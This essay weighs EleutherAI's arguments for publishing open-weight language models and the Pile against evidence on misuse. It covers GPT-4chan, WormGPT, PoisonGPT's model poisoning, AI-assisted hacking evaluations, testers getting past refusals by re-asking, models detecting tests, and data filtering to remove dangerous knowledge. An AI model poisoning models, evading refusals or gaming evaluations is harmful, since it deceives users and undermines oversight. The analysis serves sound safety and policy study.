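Black and colleagues made their claim about one model's weights, but EleutherAI also published its training code and its dataset, the Pile. These are useful to people who can afford to train their own models, and several such companies used the Pile. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, privately confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the dataset. Meta used eight of the Pile's 22 parts for OPT, according to *Dolma* (2024). Cerebras, which makes AI chips, trained a family of models on the whole dataset and used its test section to compare them with other public models, according to *Cerebras-GPT* (2023).

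| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training data from the Pile | Could anyone download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | The Pile | No |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Parts of it, with other data | No |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Meta | 175 billion | Eight parts, with other data | No, only approved researchers |
| BloombergGPT (2023) | Bloomberg | 50 billion | The Pile, with financial documents and other data | No |
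| Cerebras-GPT (2023) | Cerebras | Up to 13 billion | The Pile | Yes |

Four of these five models were larger than anything EleutherAI trained, and three of them stayed private. A dataset that volunteers had assembled to counter closed models therefore helped companies build more of them, and the help was not trivial. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), by a Microsoft and Nvidia team, calls the design of the model's training data and the methods used to curate it "a key ingredient to the success of the model".

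However, these companies could have managed without the Pile. EleutherAI's volunteers built it in their spare time with no funding, and Cottier thought producing such a dataset cost several orders of magnitude less than the computing power to train a large model. A company that could pay for training could also have paid a few engineers to collect text. Cottier estimated that using the Pile may have saved Meta more than a week.

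Writers whose books were copied into the Pile had the strongest complaint about it. One of its parts, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Its host took it down after a Danish anti-piracy group complained in 2023. By then several companies had trained models on Books3, and writers were suing some of those companies.

The training code is better evidence for the differential claim. EleutherAI built its GPT-NeoX code on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, so two of the richest developers already had the foundations. Cottier estimated that the lack of public code for GPT-3 delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months. He estimated a delay of only two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B, with an interval of one to six weeks, and attributed the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. By his best guesses, public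 code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta.

But "less funding" is a relative term. The GPT-NeoX code probably most helped groups that had access to a great deal of computing power but no large private codebase like Google's. Its later users of this kind included the start-ups Stability AI and Together and a US government laboratory, Oak Ridge. CoreWeave advertised that the code let users start a training run across hundreds of GPUs with a single line of script, which is not much help to someone who has one GPU.

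### How much the releases sped up AI development

Cottier also estimated how much public releases would speed up the field as a whole. He was 90 per cent confident that publishing training code a year or more after a new result would bring forward the top developers' future models by no more than a month. The developers he meant were Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the
code was that for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM. These developers already had equivalent private code.

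He estimated that releasing the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM sped up progress in how well language models perform practical tasks by half a month, with a 90 per cent interval of zero to two months. He reasoned that many more people could now try out prompts and fine-tuning, and he expected at least twice as much research of this kind, though he did not claim that it would be any better. He expected no significant effect on the more basic abilities that come from training on more text with more computing power, because experimenting with a finished model doesn't help anyone obtain chips or engineers.

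These are one researcher's guesses from late 2022, and nobody can check them against a world without the releases. They also concern models almost nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so EleutherAI's weights probably had a smaller effect, although GPT-J came out when people had fewer alternatives. If Cottier is roughly right, Black and colleagues were correct that their release would do little to speed up the leading labs.

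### Companies that sold the models

EleutherAI expected companies to use its models. Leahy told VentureBeat in 2021 that the group had no plans to offer a commercial API but expected CoreWeave and others to do so. When GooseAI opened the following year, CoreWeave told developers that applications built on GPT-3 would probably work with GPT-NeoX-20B after minor changes, as long as they relied only on prompts. A small company could therefore switch to a cheaper supplier or run the model itself.

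Some businesses built on these models. Anlatan, CoreWeave's partner in GooseAI, launched a paid story-writing service called NovelAI in June 2021. It ran on GPT-Neo at first, and later on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. In March 2023 Databricks, a data company then worth tens of billions of dollars, fine-tuned GPT-J to follow instructions roughly as ChatGPT does. It called the result Dolly and said the training had cost less than $30.

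CoreWeave may have gained the most. The former cryptocurrency miner became one of the largest suppliers of computing power for AI and went public in March 2025. It is unclear how much GPT-NeoX-20B contributed to this growth, but the project gave CoreWeave early experience of training large models and prominent public thanks.

Novelists, start-ups and hobbyists have less money than OpenAI, so their use of the models fits the differential claim. It fits the safety argument less well, because Black and colleagues wanted ethics and alignment researchers to have the models. Anyone could download them, and download counts don't show how people used them.

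### The heavy-tail argument

EleutherAI's leaders thought the models could do harm. In CoreWeave's announcement, Leahy said that "clear harms" were already possible, including spam, fake grassroots campaigns and chatbot addiction. But EleutherAI thought the damage from such technology was likely to be "heavy-tailed", meaning that a tiny share of cases causes nearly all of it, so it guessed that the top 1 per cent of dangerous actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the damage.

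Suppose that attackers would do 100 units of damage without a release. The strongest 1 per cent would do 99 of these and everyone else would do one. If the release multiplies the damage from the strongest attackers by s and the damage from the rest by w, then:

`added harm = 99 × (s − 1) + 1 × (w − 1)`

| Effect of the release | s | w | Added harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers unaffected, damage from the rest doubles | 1 | 2 | 1 |
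| Strong attackers unaffected, the rest do ten times the damage | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Strong attackers do 5 per cent more damage, the rest unaffected | 1.05 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Damage from strong attackers doubles, the rest unaffected | 2 | 1 | 99 |

The top row represents EleutherAI's argument. If the strongest attackers would have had the technology anyway, then s is 1, and doubling what the other attackers can do adds only 1 per cent to the total. A modest benefit to safety research could easily outweigh that increase.

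However, the argument is very sensitive to s. If a release makes the strongest attackers 5 per cent more effective, it does more harm than one that makes all the others five times as effective. EleutherAI set s to 1 because well-funded actors could build such models themselves. That is a good reason for a large state, but a skilled criminal gang could be among the most dangerous 1 per cent without having the millions of dollars and the engineers that training a model like GPT-3 took. Such a gang would depend on what others published or sold.

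The argument also assumes that weak attackers stay weak. When a few attackers do most of the damage, strengthening even one weak attacker can add a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, of whom the top ten do 9.9 units of damage each and the other 990 do about a thousandth of a unit each. If a release makes just one of the 990 as effective as one of the top ten, it adds about 9.9 units, almost ten times as much as all 990 did before. A model that only writes fluent text is unlikely to do this, because someone who wants to break into a bank still has to know how, but a model that supplies the knowledge and carries out the attack could.

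EleutherAI gave no evidence for its percentages, and they probably fit some kinds of harm better than others. Damage from cyberattacks may well be concentrated in a few cases like NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017 by an American government estimate. Several governments blamed Russia's military intelligence service for that attack. Fraud seems to be spread more widely. The FBI received about 880,000 complaints of internet crime in 2023, with reported losses of $12.5 billion. One gang can be behind several complaints, but it is hard to believe that 1 per cent of fraudsters took 99 per cent of the money. Fraud and spam are also the harms that a model like GPT-J could most plausibly assist.

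### Governments, individuals and Photoshop

Black and colleagues argued that a government or company able to train a large model is "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with it than "a random individual". This is probably true, but the people to worry about are those who go looking for a model to misuse, not random individuals. There are also far more individuals than governments. If a government is 10,000 times as likely as an individual to do such harm, then 100 governments pose the same total risk as a million individuals.

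The comparison also leaves out what the release changes. Publishing GPT-NeoX-20B didn't take a model away from any government, so governments can still do whatever harm they would have done with their own. At most, outsiders who have a model can learn how such systems work and recognise when someone is using one against them. That benefit has to come from the research in premises 1 to 3. The claim about governments is a fair complaint about who gets to hold the technology, but it doesn't show that sharing it reduces harm.

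EleutherAI's comparison with Photoshop is more useful. People learned to distrust photographs without anyone banning the program, and they might learn to distrust text in the same way. But each faked photograph took skill and time, while a language model can produce thousands of messages at almost no extra cost. Cottier thought BLOOM could produce 150 million words in a day for $240. A person writing 5,000 words every day would need more than 80 years to produce that many.

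That estimate also weakens Leahy's claim that a troll farm would be cheaper, at least for producing large amounts of text. But a propagandist also has to pay for fake accounts, local knowledge and an audience, which GPT-J didn't supply.

Photoshop is also less open than the comparison suggests. Adobe doesn't publish the source code of the versions it sells, and since 2003 the program has blocked users from opening images of many banknotes. Forgers can use other software, so this is a weak barrier, but Adobe evidently thought it was worth having. The example supports selling a powerful tool with some controls at least as well as it supports releasing one publicly.

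### Known misuse of GPT-J

Three cases involving GPT-J attracted wide attention:

| Case | Who was behind it | How well documented | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | A machine-learning YouTuber | Very well, by the person who did it | Thousands of machine-written posts, many of them hateful, on a public forum |
| WormGPT (2023) | A seller on criminal forums | Moderately; the link to GPT-J is less certain | A tool for fraud was on sale, but no victims have been publicly identified |
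| PoisonGPT (2023) | A security company | Very well, by the company | None; it was a demonstration |

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racism. He then let bots post the model's output there without telling the users. By his account, the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of everything posted in that section. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled downloads, but by then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

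The experiment exposed people to abuse without their consent, but nobody measured any lasting effect on them, and the forum was already full of such posts. It showed that one person with GPT-J could match the output of a small troll farm. It also showed that developers who release a model's weights can no longer cut off people who misuse it. In 2020, somebody used GPT-3 to post on Reddit about once a minute for a week. That bot got its text through another developer's application and stopped when that developer blocked it, but nobody could block copies of GPT-4chan in this way.

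WormGPT was closer to the misuse that OpenAI had feared. The security company SlashNext reported in July 2023 that someone was selling it to criminals as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions. SlashNext said WormGPT used GPT-J, but seems to have relied on the seller's description. Its researcher had the chatbot write an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. SlashNext sells protection against such emails, so it stood to gain from the report. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed the developer in August, and the service closed soon afterwards.

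Criminals who wanted a chatbot of this kind seem to have had little need for GPT-J by then, because they could choose from better models, some open and some closed. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products that were also named WormGPT. One used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, through an API, and the other seemed to use Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

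Mithril Security, a French company, created PoisonGPT as a warning. It used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had tested on GPT-J, to make a copy of that model give the wrong answer about who first walked on the Moon. It then uploaded the copy under a name that looked like EleutherAI's. The altered model's score on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a user would have had little reason to suspect the change. Mithril Security was developing a product to verify where a model comes from, so it also gained from the publicity.

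The same release therefore helped researchers develop a technique and others show how to abuse it. In this case the people at risk were users of open models, who can't always tell whether a model file is genuine.

None of the three cases shows enough harm to outweigh much benefit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because successful misuse is hard to detect. A criminal who runs GPT-J privately leaves no record with any company, and the victim of a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it. OpenAI could report on the state-backed hackers who used its models because it could read their requests, while EleutherAI had no comparable records.

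### What attackers do with open models in 2026

By 2026 the evidence that attackers use open models was much better, but it concerned models far stronger than EleutherAI's. GPT-J continued whatever text it received, while current models can work as agents, which carry out many steps on their own, run software and try another approach when something fails.

In a November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that security testers had designed to use AI agents to find weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to such software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

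The rise was recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the beginning of the same month, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was helping to find. In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting governments, police forces and other organisations around the world since at least October. It did not identify the groups responsible, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the warning doesn't show whether they were weak attackers who had become stronger.

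The NCSC's findings give some support to both sides. The agency said that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it also described "an uplift in capability", because AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. An attacker who can use existing methods against a thousand organisations at once is more dangerous than before.

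Strong attackers have also gained, which is harder to reconcile with the heavy-tail argument. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software, a figure from the Taiwanese security company TeamT5. These experienced hackers were using "far less capable AI", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* (2026). In July, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described another Chinese-speaking attacker who had used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia.

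If damage rose in proportion to the number of attacks, the strongest attackers would add 99 units of damage in the example above by doubling their attacks. But that damage counts against a release only if the attackers needed the release. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so its customers don't need the weights. Chinese state hackers could probably get a Chinese company's model even if the company had kept it private. EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous attackers would have the technology anyway looks reasonable for these hackers, but it is less convincing for criminals without state backing.

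Closed models don't keep criminals out either. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, collected records of what attackers had typed into AI tools on the attackers' own machines. The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*). Illegal resellers, the other source of cheap AI that the NCSC named, also depend on closed models. A company can close attackers' and resellers' accounts when it finds them, which at least slows the attackers down. The developer of an open model can't cut off attackers who have already downloaded it.

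## The claim that these models were not yet dangerous, and where the argument stops

EleutherAI argued for releasing particular models, not every model, so attacks carried out with the open models of 2026 don't by themselves refute its case for releasing GPT-J. In its 2021 post, EleutherAI said it would withhold a model with a quadrillion parameters. A year later, Black and colleagues wrote that their argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

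EleutherAI pointed out that the leading labs already had stronger models and that everyone knew scaling up worked. These are reasons to think that the release would not speed up AI development, but they have little bearing on what a malicious person could do with the model. On misuse, premise 6 depends on the group's 2021 inference that, because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous".

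EleutherAI gave no rule for models between those it considered safe and the quadrillion-parameter model it would withhold. A model that large would have about 5,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Size also became a poor guide to ability as developers learned to make small models more capable by training them on more text. No developer has published a model close to a quadrillion parameters, so EleutherAI's one explicit limit, taken literally, would allow every open release since. The group presumably meant the figure as an extreme example and would have set the actual limit lower.

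### What GPT-3's first year could show

The inference from GPT-3 works well for the danger EleutherAI had in mind, an AI that takes over soon after somebody builds it. It works less well for rare or slow dangers. Suppose someone in 2020 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that models like GPT-3 were harmless, and a 50 per cent chance that they were dangerous. If "dangerous" means a 90 per cent chance of disaster each year, one quiet year is strong evidence:

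`P(dangerous | quiet year) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%`

If it means a 10 per cent chance each year, the 0.1 becomes 0.9 and the answer is 47 per cent, so this person has learned almost nothing from the quiet year.

OpenAI also controlled access to GPT-3 throughout that year. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, explain why a good record under controlled access may not last. Once a model is public, people can remove its safeguards, and those with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it to add or strengthen a harmful ability.

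SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a closed model's safeguards can hide. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model. With all the safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Testing only the fully protected version would have revealed little about the underlying weights, and OpenAI could fix the problem because it still had the only copy.

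We now have better evidence about EleutherAI's own models than GPT-3's first year provided. People have been able to alter GPT-J as they like since June 2021, and the known cases of misuse did little measurable harm. Undetected misuse could have done more, but a catastrophe would have been hard to miss. Premise 6 was therefore very probably true of all three model families, though EleutherAI couldn't have had this evidence before it released them.

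### A release nobody can undo

Seger and colleagues write that there is no "undo" function for a public model. If a developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and people who exploit the flaw have good reason not to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

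Developers have a reason to wait because a release can't be undone, but the strength of that reason depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 10 per cent chance that the model also does 200 units of harm. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 20 = −10 units on average. Suppose also that the developer can find out within a year whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay cuts the benefit to 7 units. Waiting, and releasing the model only if it is harmless, is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 units on average. If the worst case is 20 units of harm instead of 200, releasing now is worth 10 − 2 = 8 units, which is better than waiting.

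The example assumes that the developer learns something by waiting and that nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime. For GPT-J, the second assumption would have failed within six months, because Meta published its FairSeq models. Irreversibility was therefore a weak objection to releasing GPT-J, and it is a strong one only for a model that could do serious harm.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

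EleutherAI set out to match GPT-3 but stopped at a model about a ninth of its size. In a January 2023 comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, a former participant who writes as cfoster0 gave four reasons: the group wanted to avoid a race and to make models that researchers could run on their own hardware, it had nobody to lead a larger project, and Meta had released large models of its own.

Only the first of these reasons is clearly about safety. The hardware reason follows from the group's purpose, since a model the size of GPT-3 needs at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold its weights.

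EleutherAI's retrospective supports the point about leadership. After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, the group went through "a prolonged lull", mainly because its leaders left for other jobs and most of the remaining members were busy with projects run elsewhere. Ben Wang, who had co-developed GPT-J, went to OpenAI, as did Gao. Those who stayed sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

When the group reorganised in late 2022, it felt that "the torch had been passed", because others now supplied large models. This is consistent with the original argument, since a group that releases models to give researchers something they lack has no reason to train another once someone else has provided it. But we can infer little from the group's restraint about where it would have drawn the line on danger, because it had several practical reasons to stop before that point.

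### Being behind and being harmless

EleutherAI's models were well behind the strongest models of their day and too weak to do catastrophic harm. These two conditions are easy to confuse. In 2021, any model that met the first also met the second, because even the strongest language models seemed unable to cause a catastrophe.

| | Too weak for serious harm | Capable of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
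| **At the frontier** | GPT-3 in 2020 | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| **Behind the frontier** | GPT-J in 2021 | Possibly the best open models of mid-2026 |

The two conditions separate once the frontier becomes dangerous. Let T be the date when the best closed model first has some dangerous ability, and L the time that open models take to catch up. Then:

`date when an open model has the ability = T + L`

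The lag therefore gives defenders L months, which AISI calls a preparation time, to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. AISI put L at 4 to 7 months for hacking. In April 2026, it saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to those jumps, open models would match them between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether they will.

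Black and colleagues' two circumstances would still hold for an open model released in this situation. The release would do little to speed up frontier AI development, but it might help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Their reasons for thinking a release wouldn't accelerate AI development are therefore not enough to show that the release is safe.

### Open models with hacking ability

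Tests from the summer of 2026 show how close open models had come to failing the second condition. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to test Kimi K3's hacking ability. CAISI compared the model with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released in June.

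One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack.

| Model | Weights | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete network attacks | ExploitBench score |
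|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open release planned | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts | 32% |
| Most capable US models | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 attempts | Well above both |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the frontier. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once. CAISI concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody tells it to and gives it a way into the network, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

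The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody defends the network, setting off alarms has no consequences, and the designers made sure that a path to the end existed. One success in ten is also limited evidence. But an attacker can make many attempts, and open models make them cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' listed prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused some of AISI's smaller hacking tasks, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

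In a second official assessment, which supports the first, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

Public evidence about biology seems more limited, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, August 2025) still offers a useful method. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk. This kind of test estimates how dangerous people could make a model by modifying it, which nobody could learn from GPT-3's uneventful year behind an API. It can still miss attacks that the testers didn't think of.

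### The case for restricting the strongest models

Seger and colleagues accept that open release has mostly done more good than harm, both for software and for AI. They worry about models that match or outperform people on a wide range of intellectual tasks and that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached that point, so they did not object to the release of a model like GPT-J. Biderman was among those who commented on their paper.

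Their main argument is about whether openness helps defenders or attackers more. Publishing the source code of ordinary software tends to help defenders, because many people can find a bug and a fix usually solves the problem. They expect powerful AI models to be different. Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's flaws, and often there is no simple fix. Even when there is one, they can't deliver it to every copy, and an attacker only has to remove the safeguards from a single copy.

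They recommend that developers assess a model before release, including what others could turn it into by fine-tuning, and that governments enforce this where the stakes are high enough. Staged release and structured access could provide some of the benefits of openness. They add that a model too risky to publish now may become safe later, once society is better prepared, which fits the idea of a preparation time.

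### The reply from marginal risk

Defenders of openness answer that a model's dangerous abilities aren't enough to condemn its release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. If a model gives alarming instructions that anyone can find in a library, publishing it adds little danger.

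*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their analysis. Applied to one threat from Kimi K3, they might look like this:

| Step | An unskilled criminal uses Kimi K3 to attack a small company |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | The criminal has a way into the network but can't carry out the rest of the attack |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | The criminal could hire a hacker or misuse a closed model |
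| 3. Existing defences | Software updates, monitoring, and companies that block suspicious users of closed models |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | One complete attack in ten attempts, on a simulated network with no defenders |
| 5. Difficulty of defending against it | Good security practice helps, but nobody can withdraw the model |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | How well it does against defended networks, and how easily the criminal could use something else |

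The table shows which facts would settle whether Moonshot should have published the weights, but it doesn't settle the question. Step 2 needs particular care because CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. Someone using the public versions would probably get less help, so the closed models' ability to complete 28.5 steps doesn't show that a criminal already has that much help. But attackers do misuse closed models, so the baseline isn't zero.

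Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. People can accept this finding and still disagree about what to do, mostly because they disagree about who has to prove what. Someone who thinks restrictions need evidence will conclude that the case for them hasn't been made, while someone more worried about irreversible mistakes will want the developer to gather the evidence before publishing.

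The method also has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. If each compares its model with the best one already public, every release can look like a small step. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 went six steps further than GLM-5.2. Three releases with gains of about that size would take open models from step 11 to near the end, and each developer could call its own contribution modest.

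Comparisons made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, and that current models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. It recommends setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. Defenders can learn of a danger from a new evaluation, but nobody can recall the released weights.

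### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI later tried to make open models that are harmless in a particular area because they never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with AISI and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The original idea was Biderman's.

The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that people could use for good or harm. The team searched all the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total.
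2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on expert-labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The team removed those above a set threshold.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the key terms had flagged, about 8 per cent of those in the main part of training. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

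The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, using the same design as the Pythia model of that size. To avoid testing for dangerous information directly, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless questions that serve as a proxy for such knowledge. Because a model can score 46 per cent by choosing the longest of the four answers, the team also used 1,076 questions on which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on these.

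The filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. The team cautioned that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any others in nearly every test. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the protection from one such method, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

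### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the team put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The team noted that a person who can look up the information may not need the model much.

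Filtering training data also seems to keep models from learning facts, but not from behaving badly. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

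Their models were small and were not trained as chat assistants, so the results may not hold for a model like Kimi K3. They also conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the protection for less than $100 in computing.

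That condition could matter more than the cost of computing. The WMDP Benchmark reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur, but it is unlikely to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists, and EleutherAI's own heavy-tail argument implies that such groups pose most of the danger.

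Later studies have tested filtering on other kinds of model and tried to strengthen it:

| Study | What the team removed or suppressed | Largest model | How hard it was to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Medical text | 1.8 billion | Took 13 times as many tokens as a method applied after training |
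| Maiwald and colleagues | Virus proteins | 3 billion | At most about $80 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical knowledge | 1 billion | Took over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone |

The most discouraging study is by Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, who trained models to predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Filtering the training data clearly made the larger models worse at virus proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability with few resources, although larger models needed more. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), this matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights.

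Other results are more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and found that the advantage of filtering over later suppression grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to perform worse on the unwanted subject during its main training. Both teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and neither tested a model anywhere near the frontier.

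None of these experiments deals with hacking, the dangerous ability with the strongest evidence in current open models. Hacking ability would probably be harder to filter out. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but much of the knowledge a model would use to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge, which users want it to have.

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, and noted that all of them were weaker than open models already available. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it is close to the one EleutherAI had made for GPT-NeoX-20B. But they withheld the documents their filter had removed, "in an abundance of caution". EleutherAI, which had begun by releasing the Pile to everyone, helped make that decision.
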